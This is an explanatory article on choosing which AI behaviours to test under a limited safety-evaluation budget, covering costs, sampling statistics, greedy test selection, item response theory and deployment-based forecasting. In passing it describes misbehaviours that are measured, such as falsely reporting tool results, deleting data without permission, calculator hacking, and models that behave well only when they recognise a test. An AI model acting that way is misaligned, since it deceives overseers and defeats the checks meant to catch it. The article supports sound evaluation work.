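# Choosing which AI behaviours to test when the safety evaluation budget is limited

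## What a limited budget has to buy

A behavioural safety test puts an AI model into a chosen situation and scores whether it does something its developers or users would not want. The situation may be a single typed question or a long job in a simulated office, with files, email and a customer whose requests keep changing. The model might flatter the user, help with a crime, falsely report that a program ran without errors, or delete files that nobody asked it to touch. Each kind of unwanted conduct that someone can define and score counts as one behaviour. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own.

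There is far more to test than anyone can pay for. *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods by Grey and Segerie (2025), distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do when pushed), its propensities (what it tends to do by default) and control (whether safeguards hold when the model works against them). Most unwanted behaviours are propensities. Grey and Segerie point out that risks also come from combinations. For example, a model that can both recognise a test and deceive might behave well only during tests. A list of 100 behaviours contains 4,950 pairs, and varying the language, the tools or the user adds more cases. A sensible choice of tests depends on what each one costs and what evaluators want to learn from it.

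### What one test run costs

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a "task" as a test with set inputs and success criteria, a "trial" as one attempt at the task, and a "grader" as the logic that scores the attempt. A budget is easiest to count in test runs, each of which is one scored trial. A run costs very little when the task is a short question and the grader is a few lines of code. Testing agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, costs more because the evaluator often pays several times over for the same run.

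In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the evaluator pays for a commercial system that plays the caller, for the agent under test, and for a model that judges the conversation. The full protocol takes 1,875 conversations per model, each four to five minutes long, for a total of 125 to 156 hours.

Grading a test can cost more than running it. AgentPex, the tool behind *Willful Disobedience* (2026), needs about nine model calls to check one agent transcript against the rules in the agent's instructions. PaperBench is a benchmark in which agents try to replicate published research. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model fees, and that grading it costs $66 with a small judge model or about $830 with a stronger one. Human reviewers are slower and even more expensive, but evaluators still need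 them to calibrate model graders against human judgement, as Anthropic advises.

The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face. That averages about $1.84 a run, but the cost of a single benchmark pass on the leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude.

### Why one run per situation is not enough

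A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt one time and fully comply with it the next. To measure how often this happens, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four "temperatures" (the setting that governs how much chance affects the choice of words). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

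For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time, but the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of request. Requests for copyrighted text were unstable in 89% of cases, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. An evaluator who ran each prompt once would get fairly reliable results for self-harm but not for copyright, and could not tell from the results which were reliable. Some of the instability comes from the judge model, since two judge models agreed on only 89% of labels. The models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so their results are a weak guide to the exact figures for the largest models.

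A benchmark score can vary noticeably between runs even when it is averaged over many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a software repair benchmark. The overall score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and some of the variation remained even at temperature zero.

Repeating a prompt is useful, but it leaves less money for testing different ones. Running one prompt twenty times lets the evaluator estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers once. But the evaluator learns nothing about the nineteen other prompts that the same money would have covered. The evaluator has to decide the minimum number of runs for each behaviour when dividing the budget.

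### Finding failures, estimating rates, deciding on release

The choice among these depends on why evaluators are testing, and they have at least three purposes that call for spending the budget differently.

When the goal is to *find* failures, engineers need only one example of each, so it makes sense to spread runs across many different situations where failures are likely. Anthropic suggests that a team building an agent start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is sound advice for this purpose. But because the situations are chosen for being likely to cause failures, the failure rate on them doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

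The failure rate is the share of runs, under stated conditions, in which the unwanted behaviour appears. To *estimate* it, an evaluator needs a large sample of situations as they really arise, including the dull ones. If the true rate is 2%, a thousand runs give a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes four thousand runs.

A *release decision* requires a precise estimate only when the rate of bad behaviour is near the company's threshold. Suppose a company will not ship a model that lies about its tool use in more than 1% of cases. If the model lies in 20 of 200 runs, the rate is clearly too high, and another thousand runs would waste money. Nine lies in 1,000 runs would leave the decision open, because the true rate could plausibly be above or below 1%. For a release decision, evaluators should spend runs where the results could still change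 what the company does.

Using the same number of runs for all of this works badly. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue more generally that a benchmark of fixed size either costs too much or is too unreliable, because ranking models, selecting one and testing during development require different amounts of statistical power.

### Expected harm

A failure rate on its own is a poor basis for comparing behaviours. Two more quantities matter. Severity is how much harm one occurrence of the failure does. Exposure is how often the situation that could trigger it arises in real use. Multiply the three for each behaviour, add up the products, and the result is the expected harm:

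expected harm = Σ (exposure × failure rate × severity), summed over all behaviours

The figures in this table are invented, for an assistant with about a million uses a day.

| Behaviour | Exposure (situations a day) | Failure rate | Severity (units of harm) | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising a user's bad plan | 200,000 | 5% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Falsely reporting that a tool ran | 50,000 | 1% | 10 | 5,000 |
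| Deleting data without permission | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The model deletes data once a day and gives 500 false reports a day, and the two do equal harm if a deletion has a severity of 5,000 and a false report has a severity of 10. Scoring a deletion at 500 instead would cut its estimated harm tenfold, and testing the model can't show which score is right. Tests measure the failure rate, but exposure has to come from records of use, and severity from judgement about consequences outside the laboratory. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related point about evaluations of biological risk. Nobody carries out an attack to see whether the model helps, so the tests use imperfect proxies for the risk, such as whether the model can supply relevant information.

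The formula also uses one average severity for each behaviour. This is harmless for flattery, but it may be badly wrong for a behaviour whose worst case is far more severe than its typical one.

### The rule of three

Tests can show that a model does something but not that it never does, which Grey and Segerie count among the basic limits of evaluation. If a model passes every test, we can easily calculate an upper bound on its failure rate.

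Let the true failure rate be p, and suppose the evaluator makes n independent runs. Each run passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

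Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", if n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The approximation is good even for small samples. At 20 runs it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

The ceilings are higher than most people expect. A model that passes all 50 tasks in a test could still have a failure rate as high as 6%. After a thousand runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 failures a day if the model meets the situation a million times a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But if the true rate for the deletions in the table were 0.1%, a thousand runs would show no failures 37% of the time. The evaluator could then rule out only rates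 above 0.3%. That would leave up to 15,000 units of harm a day possible, more than any other line in the table, so deletion could still be the model's worst problem.

This is the favourable case, because the derivation assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the conditions that matter. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger the failure and the rest never do. A thousand different prompts, picked at random, would almost certainly include one of the bad ones. Fifty prompts run 20 times each would miss the failure 60% of the time, because the effective sample size for this sort of failure is 50, not 1,000. A lax grader also weakens the result. If it overlooks a fifth of all failures, the ceiling after a thousand clean runs rises from 0.3% to about 0.375%. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is worse than either problem, since a model that behaves well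 only under test can produce any number of clean runs. Even without these problems, direct counting is impractical for very small failure rates, and evaluators need other ways to estimate them.

### The bill

At the leaderboard's price of $1.84 per run, a thousand runs on each of 100 behaviours would cost $184,000. If a behaviour never appeared in its thousand runs, the evaluator could put a ceiling of 0.3% on its rate. Lowering the ceiling to one in 10,000 for every behaviour would take 30,000 clean runs each, or three million runs, at a cost of about $5.5 million. Single-question tests would cost much less, and long agent tasks much more. These totals cover only one version of one model, and developers test many. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass of a software-engineering benchmark at a few hundred dollars, and a development cycle includes dozens of passes.

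Known ways to reduce evaluation costs help less than they appear to. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the cost of question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but for agent benchmarks the factor is only 2 to 3.5. Rankings survive such cuts because a small subset of the questions often accounts for the differences between models. But an evaluator who discards 99% of the runs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand. Shortening each run can also distort the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, so a shorter run may test a weaker agent than the one people will use.

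Evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while quick release cycles leave less time to run them, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), and some now take hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR, an independent evaluator, and others like it feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development and cannot easily keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request.

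Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated what happens when evaluation spending falls behind AI ability. In the model, the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, doubles about every seven months, and the cost of running a task is roughly proportional to its length. At constant prices, the cost of testing at the frontier therefore also doubles about every seven months. Bova assumed that evaluators short of money drop the hardest tasks first, and asked when they would notice that AI had crossed a danger threshold, set at tasks of roughly two weeks. With the usual kind of score, a weighted sum of the share of tasks solved at each difficulty level, tight budgets delayed the discovery and sometimes prevented it. The delay disappeared when the evaluators instead fitted a logistic curve of success against task length.

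That second result is encouraging but partly built into the simulation, because the simulated systems followed the sort of curve that the method fits. It also concerns capabilities, which can be ranked by difficulty. Deception has no agreed ranking, so an evaluator cannot count on cheap tests of small lies to reveal the rate of large ones. Waiting for prices to fall would not help much either, because many more people can use a capability by the time it is cheap. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, expects thorough testing of new capabilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, and each capability to become much cheaper to run soon after it first appears.

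### Four ways to choose

Evaluators who cannot test everything have four main ways of choosing what to test. They can aim for coverage, spreading test runs across as many of the listed behaviours and situations as possible. They can follow exposure, testing each situation in proportion to how often it comes up in real use. They can go by severity, testing the most harmful behaviours first. Or they can test adaptively, using each result to choose the next run.

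## The case for covering as many behaviours as possible

The main argument for covering as many behaviours as possible is that nobody knows before testing a new model which of its behaviours will go wrong, and an untested behaviour could have any failure rate. The first few runs on a behaviour are also the most informative. Under the rule of three's reasoning, 20 runs without a failure lower the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 100% to about 14%, while another 20 lower it only to about 7%.

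Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 runs to spend on 100 behaviours. Five of the behaviours are faulty, but the evaluator has no information about which five. The evaluator could run every behaviour 20 times, or pick ten at random and run each 200 times. This table shows how many faulty behaviours each plan would expose on average, for three failure rates.

| Failure rate of the faulty behaviours | 20 runs on all 100 | 200 runs on 10 |
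|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Spreading the runs across behaviours is far better when failures are common and slightly better when they are rare. It never does worse, as long as the evaluator has no idea where the faults are. But 20 runs are far too few to measure a failure rate, so this argument applies only to finding failures.

### How much tests overlap

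The other argument for breadth is that many tests overlap, and overlapping tests waste money. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) collected the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Models that do well in college chemistry, for example, tend to do well in high-school chemistry. The correlations are so strong that two weighted combinations of the 57 scores account for 90% of the variation. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, eight combinations are enough.

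Researchers measure this overlap with the *effective dimensionality* of a set of tests, which is roughly the number of independent measurements it amounts to. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculates it for k benchmarks as

d = k² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the benchmarks' correlation matrix. They show how the variation in scores divides among independent directions, and they always add up to k. If the benchmarks are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and d equals k. If they all order and space the models identically, one eigenvalue is k, the others are 0, and d is 1. *BenchScope* (2026), a study of 22 benchmarks, puts the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, at only 1.7.

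These figures depend a lot on which models are included. In a mixture of weak and strong models, the strong ones do better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Wang's twelve benchmarks had an effective dimensionality of 2.1 across all 295 models but 4.8 across the stronger half. A company testing a new top model should therefore expect less overlap between benchmarks than it would see in leaderboard data.

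Evaluators also can't judge the overlap between safety benchmarks from their labels. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They ran 13 open models on each benchmark's prompts and scored the replies with all five scoring methods. If two benchmarks measure the same thing under the label "privacy", their privacy rankings of the models should at least agree more closely with each other than with the same benchmark's rankings for other harms. Only four of the ten categories passed this check. The benchmarks agreed well on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

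Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer marked 97% of the replies to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer marked about 12% of the same replies as unsafe. So an evaluator who drops one of two "privacy" tests as a duplicate may lose a separate measurement.

Relying on a single benchmark leaves gaps because benchmarks emphasise different harms. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning and found six main categories of harm. One benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm.

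### Coverage and greedy selection

To choose tests for breadth, an evaluator can list the situations that matter and note which of them each available test suite reaches. The coverage of a set of suites is the number of listed situations that at least one of them reaches. If U(v) stands for the situations that suite v reaches, the coverage of a set S is the size of the union:

f(S) = | ∪ U(v) |, taken over every suite v in S

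Coverage is a *set function*, meaning it assigns a number to every possible set of suites. Suppose there are twelve situations and three suites, and the evaluator can afford two of the suites.

| Suite | Situations it reaches | Number |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Q | 7 to 12 | 6 |
| R | 1 to 4 and 7 to 9 | 7 |

With three suites it is easy to compare every pair, but with more choices comparing every combination soon becomes impossible. There are over 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 50 tests from 278. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which means repeatedly adding the suite that gives the largest immediate gain. A greedy evaluator starts with R because it covers seven situations, more than either of the others. P would then add only situations 5 and 6, while Q would add 10, 11 and 12, so the evaluator takes Q and ends with ten situations. P and Q together would have covered all twelve, because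 they overlap less with each other than with R.

Greedy selection can miss the best set, then, but there is a limit to how badly it can do. The limit follows from a property called submodularity. A set function f is submodular if, for every set X contained in a larger set Y, and every suite v outside Y,

f(X ∪ {v}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {v}) − f(Y)

A suite v always adds at least as much coverage to a set of suites X as to a larger set Y that contains X. If v adds a situation to Y, nothing in Y reaches that situation, so nothing in X does either. In the example, Q adds six situations to an empty set but only three to a set that already contains R.

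In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible for a set of the same size, provided the function is submodular, starts at zero and never falls as the set grows. If coverage is such a function, and the best k suites an evaluator can afford have coverage B, then k suites chosen greedily have coverage of at least (1 − 1/e)B. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives a short proof.

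1. At any stage, the greedy set falls short of B by some gap. Adding all k of the best suites at once would close the gap completely.
2. By submodularity, each of those suites adds at least as much by itself as it would after the others. Their separate gains therefore add up to at least the whole gap, and at least one of them must close 1/k of it or more.
3. The greedy choice is the suite with the largest gain, so it also closes at least 1/k of the gap. At most (1 − 1/k) of the gap remains.
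4. The gap is B at the start, so after k choices it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × B. This is always less than B/e, or about 37% of B.

The guarantee is stronger for small sets, at 75% for two suites and 65% for ten. The greedy pair in the example covered ten situations out of a possible twelve, or 83%. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in general, unless P = NP (which would mean that a large class of apparently intractable problems is in fact easy). The guarantee describes the worst case, and typical results are much better. Smola compared greedy choices of three benchmarks with every possible set of three, in four collections of scores. On a graded measure of coverage, greedy selection averaged at least 98.8% of the best value in each collection.

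Counting a situation as covered after a single test is generous, since one clean run only rules out failure rates above 95%. Bilmes describes a softer version, in which each test has some probability of revealing each problem. Coverage is then the expected number of problems that at least one test reveals:

f(S) = Σ [1 − Π (1 − p(u,v))]

Here p(u,v) is the probability that test v reveals problem u. The product runs over the tests in S and the sum over all the problems. This function is also submodular, so the guarantee still applies. The comparison of 20 runs with 200 used this kind of coverage.

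### What the weights decide

So far every situation has counted equally. Suppose instead that situation 6 accounts for 100 units of harm and each of the other 11 accounts for 1, for a total of 111. The greedy pair, R and Q, misses situation 6 and covers only 10 units, or 9% of the harm. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which was about the number of situations covered.

The evaluator could instead add up the harm in the situations reached, and this weighted coverage is still submodular. Suite P now scores 105 units, R scores 7 and Q scores 6. Greedy selection takes P, then Q, which adds 6 units and brings the total to all 111. The selection method is the same in both cases, so the fault lay in the weights. The evaluator had to know the right weights before testing.

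Rough weights would have been enough here. P becomes the first choice if situation 6 has a weight above 2, because P's other five situations are worth 5 and R's seven are worth 7. An evaluator who only suspected that situation 6 was several times worse than the rest would have correctly chosen P, but one with no idea of this would have chosen R. The main difficulty in testing the most harmful behaviours first is deciding where such weights should come from.

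### Selecting tests in practice

Researchers already use greedy selection to shorten lists of harmful behaviours. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, needed 50 representative behaviours out of 278 from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They used a measure called facility location, which credits every behaviour on the full list with its similarity to the closest behaviour among those selected:

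f(S) = Σ max sim(i, j), with the maximum over the selected behaviours i and the sum over all behaviours j

The name "facility location" comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. Greedy selection scored 0.629, and the best possible set would have scored 0.631. It needs fewer than 13,000 comparisons to pick 50 behaviours.

Greedy selection's near-perfect score was only 11.1% better than that of a random choice, so a random 50 behaviours would have reached about 90% of the best score. The greedy set also had the best worst-case coverage of the methods compared, but that was only 0.246. At least one of the 278 behaviours therefore had no close match among the 50, and a model could fail on it without failing on any of them. Even when the similarity measure rates two requests as close, a model may respond to them differently.

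Evaluators can also use greedy selection to choose whole benchmarks. Wang found that 7 of 12 benchmarks accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports a similar result for AI that deals with the physical world. The first six of its 12 benchmarks supplied 89% of the total value and the last four only 4.4%.

Wang's twelve benchmarks all test capabilities in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Wang expects safety benchmarks to fit the theory less well, so the result is not evidence that seven safety benchmarks could replace twelve. The 63% guarantee is also doubtful for this measure. Wang treats the measure as submodular, but Smola gives a counterexample for a measure of the same kind, and Das and Kempe's *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) derives weaker guarantees for such cases.

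Careful selection helps most when the budget is very small. With two benchmarks, Wang's greedy choice preserved the ranking of models much better than a random choice did, but with seven there was little difference. Smola found the same pattern on a collection of text-processing tasks. Selection also needs enough past results. On a collection where few models had been tested on the same benchmarks, none of the methods Smola tried was significantly better than chance. New safety tests are likely to have this problem because they have little history.

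When suites differ in cost, an evaluator should choose those with the largest gain per dollar rather than the largest gain. Smola tried this on MMLU with a budget of 1% of the questions. Scores on subjects chosen by gain per question predicted 84% of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 37% when the choice ignored the number of questions in each subject.

### Trimming benchmarks with item response theory

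Evaluators can also save money by using fewer prompts from each benchmark. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each question reveals about the person or model answering it. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied it to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

The theory gives each AI model a single safety level, θ. Each prompt has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability that the model responds safely is

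P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information that the prompt provides about the model's safety level is a²P(1 − P). A prompt is most informative when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. Take a prompt with a = 2 and b = 1. For a model at θ = 1, P is 0.5 and the information is 1. For a much safer model at θ = 3, P is 0.98 and the information is only 0.07, so the run is mostly wasted.

Many safety prompts are wasted this way. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the public leaderboard HELM Safety, found pass rates of 92% to 94% on the leaderboard's easier datasets, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

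Spagliardi and colleagues selected prompts in two ways. In one, they chose new prompts for each model as its responses came in. In the other, they built a fixed subset by repeatedly adding the prompt that most reduced uncertainty about the safety levels of known models. They then checked whether the selected prompts ranked ten other models in the same order as the full benchmark.

On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six prompts chosen for each model gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be an identical order). A fixed subset reached 0.90 with about 0.2% of the prompts. On three of the other benchmarks, the two methods cut the number of prompts by 80% to 95%. Item response theory had no such advantage on the remaining two. A random choice did just as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached 0.90 with fewer prompts than any other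 method.

Preserving a ranking is a much narrower aim than coverage, though. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 categories of risk, and six prompts can cover at most six of them. When building the fixed subsets, the researchers also discarded prompts on which the models hardly differed. Such prompts add little to a ranking, but they include any that every model fails, which may be the most important ones in the benchmark for a safety evaluator.

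The theory also treats safety as a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model may resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material it reads. Their version reduces every judgement to safe or unsafe, which loses information about severity. Estimates of a prompt's difficulty and discrimination also depend on the models used to make them, and Smola cites evidence that selections of this kind get worse when new models outperform old ones.

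Trimming is therefore a good way to compare models cheaply on a benchmark that evaluators use repeatedly. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest spending the savings on a wider range of benchmarks, which would improve coverage.

### Coverage of a list

The main objection to breadth is that coverage is always measured against a list, so an evaluator who tests every behaviour on the list learns nothing about a behaviour that nobody thought to include. In a small example of this, Smola left a group of benchmarks out of the selection process, and the selected benchmarks predicted scores on that group no better than a random set did.

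Existing lists consist mostly of failures that people already expect. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by how well people know and understand the risks each benchmark tests.

| What the benchmark tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined, known risks, such as a fixed set of prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards | 170 | 81% |
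| New examples of risks that researchers anticipate but don't fully understand | 33 | 16% |
| Problems known from other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 | 2% |
| Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 | 1% |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state what they leave uncovered. The review counts published benchmarks, so it doesn't show how AI companies divide their private testing. But an evaluator who ran all 210 would still mostly be checking for expected failures. This is a problem for the argument from ignorance, because if nobody knows where failures lie, some of them probably lie outside what the benchmarks cover.

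Defenders of breadth can reply that lists can be extended, and Yu and colleagues suggest several ways to extend them. Programs can rewrite known test prompts into stranger and more complex ones, and language models can write new tests. Developers can invite outsiders to submit failures they have found, or let several AI agents interact and watch for problems that no single agent shows. Evaluators can also borrow from other research. For example, models often do worse when their inputs differ from their training data, but few safety benchmarks test for this.

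Some of these methods have already worked. The few benchmarks designed to find unforeseen risks have revealed behaviours that get worse as models grow larger, and herd behaviour in groups of agents. Evaluators can also extend the list without restarting the selection. Smola notes that they can begin with a fixed set of required benchmarks and add to it greedily, and facility location remains submodular. The 63% guarantee then applies to the additional coverage available from new tests.

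The reply is a good one, but longer lists have drawbacks. Searching for new behaviours uses money that could have gone to testing known ones, and a coverage score can't show how much is still missing, since 90% coverage means 90% of the current list. A longer list also leaves fewer runs for each behaviour. With 2,000 runs, a list of 100 behaviours allows 20 runs each, but a list of 400 allows only five, and five runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above 45%. The evaluator then has to decide which behaviours deserve more than five runs, and a coverage score doesn't help with that.

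## The case for testing in proportion to real use

An evaluator can decide which behaviours to test more often by looking at how people use the model. If users ask for an opinion on their plan in a fifth of all conversations, a fifth of the test runs should include that request. The failures that users meet most often will tend to turn up first, and the failure rate in the tests will be an estimate of the failure rate in use. A list with 20 runs for each behaviour has neither advantage, because whoever wrote the list chose the mix of situations.

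### Operational profiles

Software engineers developed this approach long before there were chatbots. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described it in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists a system's operations and the probability of each one in real use. Musa built the profile in stages, starting with the kinds of customer who buy the system, then the kinds of user, the modes in which they run it, and finally the individual operations. Testers then draw test cases at random according to those probabilities.

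Musa's main argument for testing by the profile was that companies often stop testing because the shipping date has arrived. If they have followed the profile, the most-used operations will have had the most testing, and the product will be about as reliable as that amount of testing could make it.

The argument is strong because faults differ greatly in how often users trigger them. Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the company's large software products would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running time. Finding and fixing such a fault does almost nothing for users, unless the failure would be disastrous.

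### Random testing and partition testing

Many testers instead divided the possible inputs into classes that they expected the program to handle alike, and tested at least one input from each class. This method, called partition testing, resembles the coverage approach to AI behaviours. Random testing draws inputs as they arise, without dividing them into classes.

Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos questioned the apparent advantage of partition testing in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). In their simulations, random tests were nearly as likely to find a failure as the same number of partition tests. Random tests also took less work to produce, so they could often be the better choice.

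Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng worked out when each method wins in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991). Let θ be the failure rate over all use. The chance that n random runs find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If the tester instead makes nᵢ runs in each class i, where the failure rate is θᵢ, the chance is

1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Suppose 90% of an assistant's use is ordinary chat and 10% involves tools, and the assistant fails in 1% of all uses. The table shows the chance of finding a failure in 20 runs.

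| Where the failures are | 20 random runs | 10 runs in each class | 18 chat runs, 2 tool runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in tool use, which fails 10% of the time | 18% | 65% | 19% |
| All in chat, which fails 1.1% of the time | 18% | 11% | 18% |

The equal split is far better than random testing if the failures are in tool use, but clearly worse if they are in chat, because half the runs then go to tool use, which has no failures. Weyuker and Jeng showed that, in general, partition testing does best when a small class consists mostly of failing inputs, and does badly when it spends many runs on small classes without any.

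In the last column, each class gets runs in proportion to its share of use. T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu proved in 1994 that this split is at least as likely to find a failure as random testing. In both cases, the chance that all n runs pass is the nth power of the classes' mean pass rate, weighted by share of use. The mean is geometric for the proportional split and arithmetic for random testing, and a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. The gain can be tiny, as it is here.

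So dividing up the inputs helps when the tester has a good idea where the failures are. It can also make the failure rate in testing differ from the rate in real use. In the top row of the table, 5% of the runs in the equal split would fail on average, although only 1% of real uses do. The tester can correct this by weighting each class's failure rate by its share of use, but must know the shares to do so.

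### Replaying real conversations

Musa's way of writing an operational profile wouldn't work for a chatbot, because its users can type anything. But the company that runs the chatbot has records of what they typed. OpenAI uses these records in a method called Deployment Simulation, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes in five steps.

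1. **Sample.** The evaluators pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model, which the company has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search goes through the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
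4. **Freeze the forecasts.** The evaluators add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades each behaviour, and count. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain a false claim about tools, the forecast for the new model is 20 per 100,000.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders score a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the evaluators compare the results with the forecasts.

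The count in the fourth step gives the share of all replies in which the failure occurs, so it already combines exposure and failure rate. An evaluator who has it needs only severity to calculate expected harm. The fifth step is unusual in safety testing, where evaluators seldom find out how well their test results predicted anything.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of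 dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Such prompts were available for only nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate of a failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

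Extremist content accounts for three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so each case was a tie, which the researchers counted as a miss. Leaving out extremism narrows the lead over Challenging Prompts to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. But the ties also illustrate a weakness of difficult prompts, because an evaluator learns nothing more from them once every model passes.

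The forecasts did less well against the much cheaper method of assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Deployment Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Four of the categories illustrate the mixed results, with rates given per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Real rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
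|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. For fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been much more accurate. Many rates hardly changed between the two models. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the eleven where it changed more. A company can't know before release which rates will change, but it most needs to know about large unexpected rises, so the method is more useful than its average score suggests.

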